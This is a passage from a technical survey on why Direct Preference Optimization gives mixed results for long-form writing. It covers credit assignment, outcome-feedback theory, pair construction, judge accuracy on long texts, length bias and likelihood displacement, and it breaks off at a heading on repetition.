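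Prose differs from mathematics in ways that weaken the analogy. A solution can be cut at its first wrong step, since everything before that step may be correct and everything after it rests on a mistake. A 4,000-word article rarely has one point where it goes wrong. Its faults are usually matters of degree, such as a slow passage or a repeated example, and the next section can still be excellent. Some passages can't be judged on the spot, because a digression in the second section may prove useful in the eighth. The analogy works best for factual consistency. If a story gives a house to one heir in chapter two and to another in chapter six, the second statement is wrong in much the same way as a faulty step in a proof.

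### Whether many pairs restore local credit

Training uses thousands of pairs, though, so a verdict on the whole text that is right about a given section only 60% of the time is still informative, and its errors tend to cancel. If stock summaries make texts worse, they will appear more often in rejected texts than in chosen ones. Over many pairs, the updates on neutral sentences then roughly cancel, while the updates against the summaries accumulate. For a text with $n$ sections, the verdict's accuracy on one section exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The number of pairs needed to detect that excess grows with its inverse square, so ten times as many sections require about ten times as many pairs.

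This works better when the flaw is common. If a flaw lowers a ten-section text's quality by one standard deviation of a section's quality, a text without the flaw beats a text with it 59% of the time. In 2,500 pairs, if 5% of texts have the flaw, about 238 pairs have it in only one text. The flawed text loses roughly 140 of those and wins 98, which is unlikely to be chance. If one text in 200 has the flaw, there are only 25 such pairs, and the expected result is 15 losses and 10 wins, which chance often produces.

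Averaging should therefore correct frequent habits but miss rare faults, unless the model can recognise, for example, many different contradictions as one kind of fault. The LongWriter models' awkward transitions and repeated patterns are frequent habits, so a coarse verdict should have been able to reduce them. This suggests that the credit-assignment view does not fully explain the English results. So does the gain on Chinese prompts, which came from the same kind of verdict.

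Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, give a theoretical reason to expect local credit from DPO. They treat each token as an action and the text so far, including the prompt, as a state $s_t$. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the value of that state, meaning the total reward that the best model can expect from there on, after the penalty for drift. For that model, the implicit reward of a single token $a_t$ is

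$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

A token's credit is its own reward plus the change it makes to the text's value, or expected future reward. When these credits are added up over a complete text, the intermediate values cancel and the only value left is that of the prompt, which both responses in a pair share. A loss computed from totals can therefore have a solution in which every token carries the right credit.

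The result requires that both texts are complete responses to the same prompt, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the sum of each text's token rewards. Pairs of complete articles meet the first condition, and the second is a simplification. More importantly, the result describes the ideal solution, and the paper acknowledges that how close a trained model comes to it depends on the training data.

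There is little evidence that training on whole responses teaches a model, in practice, which tokens made a response better or worse. The team trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on short summaries of Reddit posts. In their main example, they altered a correct summary so that a job offer of 38,000 became 250,000 and an entry-level position became a management position. The token-level rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. Errors that contradict the prompt in a summary of a few dozen words are much easier to locate than a weak section in a long article, and the team called for larger studies.

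Other researchers have found token-level rewards imprecise. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which a modified version of DPO identifies the decisive words, such as "descending order", better than the plain version. *Step-Controlled DPO* reports a similar comparison for mathematics, after training on rejected solutions whose errors begin at a known step. Both comparisons are qualitative and come from developers of rival methods. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards during training and found that the fifth of tokens with the largest rewards at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end. Such shifts could reflect learning as well as noise, but they make it risky to judge which tokens deserve credit from a single checkpoint.

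Another way to get local credit from outcome labels is to train a separate verifier. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains one only on whether final answers were right, then uses it to score every partial solution. If training succeeds fully, each score estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer, so a sharp drop from one step to the next marks a likely error. This method assigns credit before the writing model is trained, whereas in whole-response DPO the writing model has to learn it from preferences between whole responses.

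### What learning theory proves about outcome feedback

Several recent theorems concern how much more data a learner needs when it sees one label per trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions) instead of one per step. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that the increase is at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. They concluded that any performance gap between the two kinds of feedback in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Their theorem assumes that the quality of a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards, that the learner's set of candidate reward functions includes the true one, and that the data cover the states and actions that a better policy would reach.

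The proof requires different trajectories to pass through the same state. A fitted reward might overrate one opening and underrate its ending by the same amount, leaving the total correct. If other trajectories pass through the same midpoint but end differently, the mistake becomes detectable because the errors no longer cancel. This works for a robot that can reach one position by many paths, but in text the state is everything written so far, so two articles that differ in their first word never share a later state.

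Jia and colleagues concede this for token-by-token DPO, where the coverage condition essentially becomes a condition on complete texts, which is far more demanding. If a better model makes each token just 1% more probable than the reference model does, a text of 4,000 tokens becomes about $2\times10^{17}$ times as probable. Their reassuring result therefore does not carry over directly to long-form DPO. Such training could still work, because these are worst-case guarantees and a neural network treats similar passages alike even when the preceding texts differ.

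In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate how much more data a learner needs with one label per trajectory than with one per step. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy over $H$ steps, a learner with trajectory labels needs data in proportion to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, while the known lower bound for step labels is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ remains even in a problem with two actions and nothing to learn about how actions lead to new states, so it comes entirely from combining $H$ rewards into one number. Pairwise preferences give the same dependence on $H$. For ten sections, this suggests a need for ten times as much data, in line with the simple averaging argument, though the theorem relies on a similar coverage condition and concerns a different algorithm from DPO.

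Their other main result is that the number of labelled trajectories needed can grow as $2^H$ if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds. Their bound implies about 270 million for 30 steps. The hard cases are those in which almost every trajectory fails, so a model that already solves half its problems needs far fewer. Still, a proof fits this all-or-nothing pattern far better than an article does, because eight good sections of an article keep most of their value beside two weak ones. Finer feedback should therefore help less in prose than in mathematics.

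Outcome feedback can be inefficient even when a task is short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that gather new data as they go. They found an efficient method for learning from outcome feedback under general conditions, but they also constructed a two-step problem in which outcome feedback requires far more data than step feedback, with a gap that grows exponentially with the number of unknown features in the reward.

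Whether shorter segments help also depends on the form of the verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each trajectory into $m$ equal segments and gave the learner feedback on each one. When the feedback was the sum of the rewards in a segment, using more segments hardly helped. When it was a thumbs up or down, the learner's losses contained a factor of $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in the trajectory and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. If $Hr_{\max}$ is 10, that factor is 148 for one segment and 2.7 for five. The total reward for a long segment can be so high or low that the verdict is nearly always the same, and it then reveals little about individual steps.

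This theorem supports the view that one verdict is too coarse better than the others do, because DPO's verdicts are also binary. But Du and colleagues model a verdict on a single segment, whereas DPO compares two texts. Two articles from the same model tend to have similar totals, and the typical difference between those totals grows with the square root of the number of sections, more slowly than the totals do. The exponential penalty should therefore be much milder for pairs.

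Step-level pairs also have a theoretical guarantee, but one of its conditions is hard to meet in writing. According to a theorem in *GPO* (2025), DPO on alternative next steps has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage, meaning how much better the final outcome is likely to be after this step than after an average one. The theorem assumes that the reference model wrote both continuations and that the preference between them follows the advantage. In mathematics, researchers can estimate the advantage by finishing a solution many times from each step and counting the correct answers. For an article, they would have to write and judge many endings for every continuation. A judge that scores a continuation without seeing any endings may prefer a lively passage that leaves no good way to continue the article.

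## The view that the training pairs are at fault

Ping and colleagues suggest in a single sentence that the flat scores could also be due to the difficulty of "maintaining response quality when directly sampling long responses generated by DPO". This might mean that a model writes worse at length after DPO, or that long answers sampled from a model make poor training pairs.

Their own scores give little support to the first reading. Above 4,000 words, whole-response DPO raised the quality scores of both LongWriter models, but only by amounts within the noise. The trained models scored lower on the longest texts than on shorter ones, but so did the untrained models. Even GPT-4o's score dropped from about 93 to 81.2, although it rarely wrote texts that long. Models in general seem to write less well at that length, and DPO did not cause the problem.

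The second reading has better support. *SPAR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Ping and colleagues cite for their sentence, is about how to build preference pairs. It does not measure whether quality falls as texts get longer, and it uses DPO with good results.

### Irrelevant differences between sampled answers

Cheng and colleagues wanted to teach models to follow instructions with several constraints. One of their examples is a request for a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details". Two independent samples might be retellings of *Little Red Riding Hood* and *Hansel and Gretel*. If only the first ends with that sentence, it becomes the chosen text. DPO then promotes everything in *Little Red Riding Hood* and demotes everything in *Hansel and Gretel*, although the only relevant difference is the final sentence.

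The proposed remedy is to correct only what made an answer fail. The system has an actor and a refiner, which start from the same model. The actor writes several answers to each prompt, and the refiner judges each one five times and takes the majority verdict on whether it follows the instruction. When an answer fails, the refiner writes several revisions, judges them, and revises those again until one passes or the search budget runs out. If a revision passes, it becomes the chosen text and the failed answer becomes the rejected one.

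Three rounds of this training, each with about 5,000 pairs, raised a LLaMA3-8B model's average IFEval score from 78.0 to 81.8, just above GPT-4-Turbo's 81.3. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as how often a keyword appears.

SPAR applied DPO to whole responses, with one verdict per pair, and it worked, which counts against the idea that a single verdict is always too coarse. The revision repeats most of the failed answer, so the upward and downward pushes on the probability of the shared wording largely cancel, and most of the remaining push falls on the correction. The two explanations therefore overlap, because carefully edited pairs can provide some local credit without any change to the loss.

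To isolate the effect of irrelevant differences, Cheng and colleagues built two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to write a given letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. The rejected answer was always in lower case and had the wrong count. The correct answer was in lower case in the "refined" pairs and in upper case in the "interfering" pairs. With interfering pairs, the model quickly learned to write capitals but was slower to learn to count. In the other task, a story had to begin and end with given sentences, and the rejected story lacked one of them. The refined pairs added the missing sentence to the same story, while the interfering pairs put both sentences around a different story. Refined pairs worked much better in both tasks. In the story task, interfering pairs even made the model less accurate than before training.

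The letter task exaggerates the problem, because every chosen answer was in capitals. When samples are independent, the choice of fairy tale would normally be unrelated to which ending is correct, so its effect should average out over many pairs. The story task is closer to real sampling, and its result is more worrying, unless the replacement stories differed from the originals in some regular way that the model could pick up.

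Cheng and colleagues also removed the refinement data from their full training procedure, which presumably left pairs of independently sampled answers. They report how much the scores fell, which lets a reader calculate the scores and compare them with those of the model before DPO.

| LLaMA3-8B | Before DPO | DPO without refinement | DPO with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, prompts with every requirement met | 73.4 | 75.4 | 78.0 |
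| IFEval, single requirements met | 80.6 | 82.1 | 83.7 |
| FollowBench (more subjective constraints) | 66.8 | 65.7 | 68.8 |

Without refinement, the model kept about half of the gain on IFEval and got worse on FollowBench. The 2.6-point gap in the first row is only 14 prompts, so some of it could be chance, but the difference is in the same direction on all three measures. Ordinary sampled pairs seem to be a weaker training signal for this kind of task, but still of some use.

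The refined pairs differed less from ordinary ones than the fairy-tale example suggests. The two answers in a refined pair had an average string similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for independent samples, so refinement removed about a third of the measured difference between answers.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to writing quality. Plot is a distraction when judging whether a story ends with a certain sentence, but it is part of what a judge rates when assessing the story's quality. Pairs that always share a plot and an outline could not teach a model to choose better ones. SPAR's approach suits faults that an editor could fix in place, such as a contradiction, a repeated example or a missing section. Ping and colleagues similarly have their model rewrite low-scoring chosen passages with the help of critiques.

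### Why longer texts make weaker pairs

Sampled pairs may also become less informative as texts get longer, because good and bad sections average out. If the quality of a one-section text follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of four samples averages 1.03 above the mean and the other three average 0.34 below it. The usual method pairs the best sample with a random one of the other three, so the average gap is about 1.37.

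Now suppose that each text has ten sections whose qualities are independent, and that the text's quality is their average. That average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, so the gap shrinks to 0.43. The chosen text is still better, but by less than half the standard deviation of a single section's quality.

The judge's error may not shrink in the same way. In the earlier calculation about sections, the judge always recognised the better text. Suppose instead that its rating of any text, short or long, has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. It then picks the better of two random samples with probability $\tfrac12+\arctan(s/0.5)/\pi$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of text quality. It also sometimes makes mistakes when picking the best of four, which reduces the true gap in quality further.

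| | One section | Ten independent sections | Ten sections, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best of four and a random other, with a perfect judge | 1.37 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| The same gap with judge error | 1.23 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Chance that the judge picks the better of two texts | 85% | 68% | 78% |

If sections vary in quality independently, the true gap is about five times smaller in long texts than in short ones. It would be only about three times smaller if the judge made no errors. The problem is milder if a text with one good section tends to have others (last column).

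As the two responses in a pair get longer, the difference in their average quality shrinks, but irrelevant differences still affect nearly every sentence. With longer pairs, DPO therefore raises or lowers the probability of more text, with less reliable grounds for doing so.

One simple remedy would be to use the worst of the four samples as the rejected text. With a perfect judge, this would widen the average gap from 1.37 to 2.06 for one section and from 0.43 to 0.65 for ten. With ten samples, the gap between best and worst would be 3.08 for one section and 0.97 for ten. *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs with a large contrast generally worked better than pairs with a small one, and that a mixture of the two was often best. In long-form writing, though, the worst sample may be one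 that got stuck repeating itself, and a model trained on such pairs would mostly learn to avoid breakdowns.

Poor contrast between the paired responses cannot fully explain the flat English scores, because LongWriter built its pairs in much the same way and still improved quality on Chinese prompts.

### How well judge models compare long texts

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured judge error by testing more than 20 judge models on responses written by more than 15 models. The responses covered five kinds of task: question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Except in reasoning, each test item has one chosen response and three rejected ones, and a judge model is right only if it ranks the chosen one first, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

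The 328 writing prompts come from LongWriter's fine-tuning data. Chosen responses average 2,779 tokens and rejected ones 2,090, so a judge that favoured longer texts would probably do better than chance. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen response was clearly better than all three others. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with this procedure rather than with human readers.

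Among the judges with the highest overall scores, the best on the writing prompts reached 83.1%. It was a classifier, a language model with an added output layer that produces a score directly. Huang and colleagues tested general-purpose models both by asking them to pick the best of four responses and by asking them to score each response separately.

| Accuracy on writing prompts | Picking the best of four | Scoring each separately |
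|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 36.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.9% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 40.3% |

Separate scoring matters here because it is the usual way to build long-form pairs. Five of the six models did much worse at it. Huang and colleagues explain that the models often gave several responses the same score, which counts as an error. Ties should matter less in the long-form experiments, where the reward is an average over seven ratings.

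When asked simply to pick the best response, GPT-4o agreed with the labels only 57% of the time, which is odd because the labels came from its own scores. It had produced those scores by writing weighted criteria and applying them one by one, and Gemini later confirmed the resulting verdicts. The way researchers ask for a judgement can evidently matter a great deal, even with the same model.

These figures may overstate how reliable the labels in long-form DPO are. In the benchmark, strong proprietary models wrote many of the chosen responses and smaller models wrote most of the rejected ones, and the validation step kept only clear cases. In a DPO pair, one model writes both texts, so they are likely to be closer in quality. But the judges in the table and in the long-form experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better.

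Huang and colleagues conclude that current reward models lag behind on long texts, but the overall scores are weak evidence that length is the reason. The 22 leading judges in their comparison averaged about 70% on Long-form RewardBench and about 72% on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. The two tests contain different material, so a two-point difference means little.

Another of their experiments tests length more directly. They had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and made two copies of each. They inserted factual errors or harmful statements into one copy, and similar statements that were true or harmless at the same places in the other. The copies were otherwise identical. Each copy had one insertion per 1,000 tokens, so the errors were not more diluted in longer responses. This gave 7,200 pairs.

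GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as responses got longer. If its errors had averaged out over the text, longer responses with more insertions should have been easier to judge. Its error apparently grows with length, so it seems to do worse than the calculation above assumed. The classifier in this experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, handled longer responses much better.

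GPT-4o missed more errors in the middle of a response than at the beginning or end, and the Skywork model was best at detecting errors near the end. If a judge that labels DPO pairs has the same bias, a contradiction in the middle of an article will affect the label less than a weak ending does. Training on many such pairs would improve endings and leave the middle largely uncorrected, because the bias does not cancel out as random labelling errors do.

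Some of these weaknesses may be fixable. Huang and colleagues trained their own judges on pairs of different lengths. Judges that generate their verdict as text tended to be more accurate when trained on longer examples, while classifiers performed about equally well at every length.

### Better labels for answers about long documents

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case that whole-response DPO can work if the labels are good. Its tasks have long inputs. A model reads a document of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and answers a question about it or summarises it. GLM-4 scores each answer from 0 to 10 on four dimensions, and the reward is the average.

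Two of the dimensions, helpfulness and logicality, depend mainly on the question and the answer. GLM-4 rates these directly, after writing a short analysis. For faithfulness, it splits the answer into factual statements, and a retrieval system finds the five most relevant passages of the document for each one. GLM-4 then classifies whether these passages support the statement fully, partly or not at all. For completeness, it takes notes on everything relevant to the question in each 4,096-token chunk of the document, then checks the answer against these notes for omissions. This procedure takes dozens of model calls per answer, but it replaces one overall impression with many small checks, whose random errors should partly cancel.

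Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and used the best and worst as a pair. They compared this with two other methods. One used a reward model for short texts, which took only the question and the answer as input. The other always treated an answer by GLM-4 as chosen and one by the smaller model being trained as rejected.

| Average score on long-document tasks | Before DPO | Short-text reward model | GLM-4's answer as chosen | LongReward |
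|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.6 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Training used DPO on complete answers in every case, so the differences come from the pairs and their labels. For the Llama model, LongReward produced four times the gain that the reward model did. GLM-4's answers were presumably better than anything the smaller models could sample, but they helped less as chosen texts than the smaller models' own well-judged samples.

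Human judgements support the result. Two members of the team compared answers to 50 questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the Llama model trained with LongReward in 54% of cases and the original in 8%, with ties in the rest.

LongReward's labels were also better. On 464 pairs that the team had labelled by hand, LongReward matched the human choice 66.2% of the time and the short-text reward model 58.3%. Asking GLM-4 directly which of two answers was better gave 57.1%, even though it had the document and the same four criteria. LongReward beat the 50% expected from guessing by about twice as much as the reward model did. By the usual statistics of averaging, a researcher would therefore need about four times as many pairs with the reward model's labels to get the same information. Whole-response DPO can evidently work well even when a third of the labels are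 wrong.

This is harder to apply to long outputs because, as Ping and colleagues point out, LongReward requires a source document, and a user who asks for an article or a story usually supplies none. The dimensions that use the document, faithfulness and completeness, also matter most. Without either, agreement with human choices fell from 66.2% to 57.8%, slightly below the short-text reward model. Leaving out helpfulness or logicality lowered it by only three or four points.

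The answers were also much shorter than the texts in the long-form writing experiments. After DPO with LongReward, they contained about 30 separate facts on average, up from about 20, which suggests a few hundred words at most. A judge can check 30 facts one by one, but a novel chapter has no comparable list, and many of its faults are in pace or structure.

Summarisation is the task in this comparison that most resembles extended writing, and its scores are less encouraging than the averages. LongReward raised the Llama model's score from 39.6 to 43.2 and the GLM model's from 42.1 to 48.5, but the short-text reward model, which was not given the documents, raised them almost as much, to 42.7 and 48.2. Nearly all of LongReward's advantage over it came from question answering, where an answer can be plainly wrong or incomplete. Better labels may therefore help open-ended writing less than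 the averages suggest.

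## The view that the loss mishandles length

Some researchers see a problem in the DPO formula itself, which better labels and cleaner pairs don't change. The implicit reward adds up one term per token, so it tends to grow with the length of the text. As a result, training on a long pair might stop before the model has learned much from it, or the model might learn to write longer texts instead of better ones.

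### How long pairs can saturate the loss

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales every update from a pair, and it falls from 0.5 towards zero as the margin $m$ grows. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of every token in the chosen text by 0.01 and lowered that of every token in the rejected text by the same amount. Each token's probability has changed by only about 1%. If both texts have $n$ tokens, the margin is $0.002n$.

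| Tokens in each text | Margin | Factor $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2,048 | 4.1 | 0.016 |
| 4,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |

The short pair still trains the model at four-fifths of the initial strength. The model has almost stopped learning from the 4,000-token pair, although it would still write much as it did before.

A smaller $\beta$ would delay this. At 0.005, the 4,000-token pair has a margin of 0.4, the same as the 200-token pair has at 0.1. But a smaller $\beta$ also weakens the penalty for drift, and no single value suits both the long pairs and the ordinary chat pairs that the long-form experiments mixed. A long pair's gradient sums over more tokens, so the long pairs could dominate the first updates and then contribute little to later ones.

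The *Deep-Reporter* training on long reports shows signs of saturation. Its final loss of 0.024 implies that the factor had also dropped to about 0.024, a twentieth of its starting value. But the updates may not stop completely when the loss is small. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, reports that the rejected answer's part of the gradient can remain disproportionately large and noisy when that answer was easy to reject.

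### When margins are too small

Ping and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that complete answers give indistinct margins. Both problems are possible because the margin depends on the direction of each token's shift. The example above assumes that every token shifts in the helpful direction. If shifts of the same size were random in sign, they would mostly cancel, and the margin for two 4,000-token texts would typically be about 0.09 instead of 8.

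Large margins are therefore likely when chosen and rejected texts differ in a regular way that the model can learn, such as in tone or completeness. The model can also produce large margins on the training pairs by memorising them. Margins are likely to be small on new pairs whose differences in quality are irregular.

Overlap between the two texts also reduces the margin. *TPO* (2024), a study of reasoning tasks, describes this effect in answers from the same preference tree, which may share long stretches of text. But two articles sampled independently share little text, so this effect applies more to revised texts and alternative continuations than to whole-response pairs.

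### Length exploitation in short answers

The best-known evidence that DPO mishandles length comes from much shorter texts. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences about dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summary data, but the trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

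Park and colleagues then examined the implicit reward. It had little or no relation to length on the training data, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the tuned model's own answers. They concluded that the model exploits length outside the range of its training data.

But part of that correlation would appear even if training taught the model nothing about length. When a tuned model samples a token, the expected value of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that token is never negative, because the model tends to pick tokens that training made more probable. Each extra token therefore adds to the expected reward, so the doubled answers are better evidence of exploitation than the variance figure.

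To correct the bias, the team added $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the margin, where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers and $\alpha$ is an adjustable constant. This weakens the update when the chosen answer is longer and strengthens it when the chosen answer is shorter. In the dialogue task, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). GPT-4, the judge, preferred DPO's answers most often at that point. The corrected version kept improving for two epochs and finished ahead, with answers almost half as long.

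DPO can shorten answers as well as lengthen them. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) used it to help a Llama-3-8B model recall facts from stories it had already been trained on. The chosen texts were brief reference answers, and the rejected ones were the model's own answers, which were longer in at least 98% of pairs. Ordinary DPO shortened the average output from 28 words to 15. At twice the learning rate, however, the average rose to 223 words, and more than a third of the outputs no longer contained an answer in the required format. The preference data seem to determine at first whether answers get longer or shorter, but length can become erratic when training goes too far.

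### The length-sensitivity argument

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the loss itself favours long answers, whatever the data. They take its slope with respect to the probability of each answer and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right|\Big/\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}.$$

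Longer texts usually have lower probabilities, since each token multiplies the total by a number below one. The DPO loss is therefore usually steeper with respect to the longer answer's probability. The team infers that when the chosen answer is longer, DPO mainly promotes it. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO mainly suppresses it, which does not necessarily make the shorter chosen answer more likely. Together, these effects would make a model verbose.

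The formula is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. If the chosen text has 1,000 extra tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, the ratio is about $10^{222}$, a far greater imbalance than occurs in any training run. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and a parameter's effect on a text's probability is proportional to that probability, so the ratio cancels exactly. The loss's slopes with respect to the two log-probabilities have the same size, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, at any length. Length still creates some imbalance, because a longer text contributes more tokens to the update, but it is much milder.

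The proposed remedy, LD-DPO, can be useful even if the argument for it fails. It leaves the log-probabilities of tokens up to the length of the shorter answer unchanged and multiplies those of all later tokens by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the later tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO on six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In a length-adjusted comparison, Llama-3-8B-Instruct beat a GPT-4 model in 38.3% of cases before training, 40.2% after DPO and 44.0% after LD-DPO, with average answers of 326, 393 and 308 tokens. LD-DPO also scored higher than DPO for the other five models. The best $\alpha$ for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.5, and performance declined as $\alpha$ approached 0, which suggests that the extra text contained useful information about quality as well as padding.

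Other length corrections have had less success. In an appendix, *SimPO* (2024) tests DPO with rewards divided by the number of tokens, which would also counter saturation. This change clearly helped in only one setting, where the preference data had a strong length bias. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling team at Ant Group reports that a length penalty shortened its models' outputs without improving overall performance. Ordinary DPO did better, particularly in mathematics and coding, and the team suspects that the penalty discouraged the long solutions that hard problems need. A general length penalty could do similar harm in writing when a user requests a 5,000-word article.

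### A length-corrected loss on long reasoning

The closest test on long outputs comes from reasoning tasks. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with LD-DPO on a 32-billion-parameter model. For each question, the chosen and rejected texts were the best and worst answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The chosen answers averaged about 25,100 characters and the rejected ones 22,700. The study tested both methods on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, instruction following (IFEval) and general requests.

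| | Average output, tokens | IFEval output, tokens | IFEval score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6,273 | 1,073 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| DPO | 7,839 | 1,363 | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| LD-DPO | 7,445 | 1,307 | 74.5 | 74.9 |

DPO lengthened outputs by 25% and LD-DPO by 19%. Most of the difference between their average scores comes from IFEval, where DPO lost 13 points. On the other benchmarks, DPO raised the average from 71.3 to 73.7 and LD-DPO to 75.0. So ordinary DPO on very long texts can improve a model, at least when the texts are solutions with checkable answers.

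Tian and colleagues think that a bias towards long, redundant answers probably caused the drop in IFEval scores. But in their own results, LD-DPO's answers on IFEval were only 4% shorter than DPO's, yet it scored almost 15 points higher. The extra length alone can hardly explain that gap. The cause may be other differences in what the two models learned, or perhaps an unlucky training run.

Their loss formula suggests one such difference. It applies $\alpha$ to the model in training but not to the reference model, so the margin no longer starts at zero. Suppose the chosen text has 1,000 extra tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. With their settings ($\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.3), the pair starts with a margin of about 36, so it has almost no effect on training from the first step. If the rejected text is longer by the same amount, the margin starts at about −36 and the pair gets full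 weight.

Taken literally, the formula would make LD-DPO on long texts learn mostly from pairs where the rejected text is longer. This hardly matters when two chat answers differ by a few dozen tokens, but two articles can easily differ by a thousand. Anyone applying LD-DPO to long-form writing should therefore check whether their code treats the reference model the same way as the trained model.

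### When the chosen text becomes less probable

DPO can also lower the probability of the chosen text. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss improves.

The preferred response can lose most of its probability even when training uses a single prompt with one-word answers. When the team trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a more practical test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

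Their theory attributes displacement to similarity between the two answers, as the model represents them internally. At each token the model computes a hidden embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and rejected answers. The similarity score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets are an inner product, which is larger when two vectors point the same way. Pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement.

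Since the score uses sums, length affects it. If both answers have the same average embedding $h$ and lengths $n_w$ and $n_l$, the score becomes $n_w(n_l-n_w)\lVert h\rVert^2$, which is positive when the rejected answer is longer and negative when the chosen one is. Two long articles by the same model on the same subject may well have similar averages, so the theory suggests that displacement is a greater risk when the rejected article is longer. Nobody seems to have tested this on long-form writing.

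A fall in the chosen text's probability isn't necessarily harmful. If every token of a 4,000-token article becomes 1% less probable, the whole article becomes about $e^{40}$ times less probable, but the model had almost no chance of generating that exact article anyway. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to equally good answers. In writing, the probability could move to other articles of the same quality, or to articles with the same faults as the rejected one. The log-probability of the chosen text does not distinguish between these cases.

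The common remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen text probable:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The Ling team used such a term, with $\lambda$ at 0.05, in the second phase of its DPO training. The term doesn't saturate, so on long texts it can outweigh the DPO part. At a margin of 8 and $\beta$ of 0.1, the DPO part gives each token a weight of about 0.00003. If the added term is a plain sum over tokens, its weight per token stays at 0.05, about 1,500 times as much, and training becomes mostly ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen texts. If the term is an average over 4,000 tokens, the two weights are of similar size.

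In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores worked better than adding this term. They recommend data in which the chosen and rejected answers are clearly distinct. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that closely matched, revised pairs taught a model to follow instructions better than independent samples did. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because similarity of wording and similarity of summed embeddings are different measures. Still, a researcher who creates closely matched pairs by editing long texts should watch for displacement.

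### Repetition after preference training

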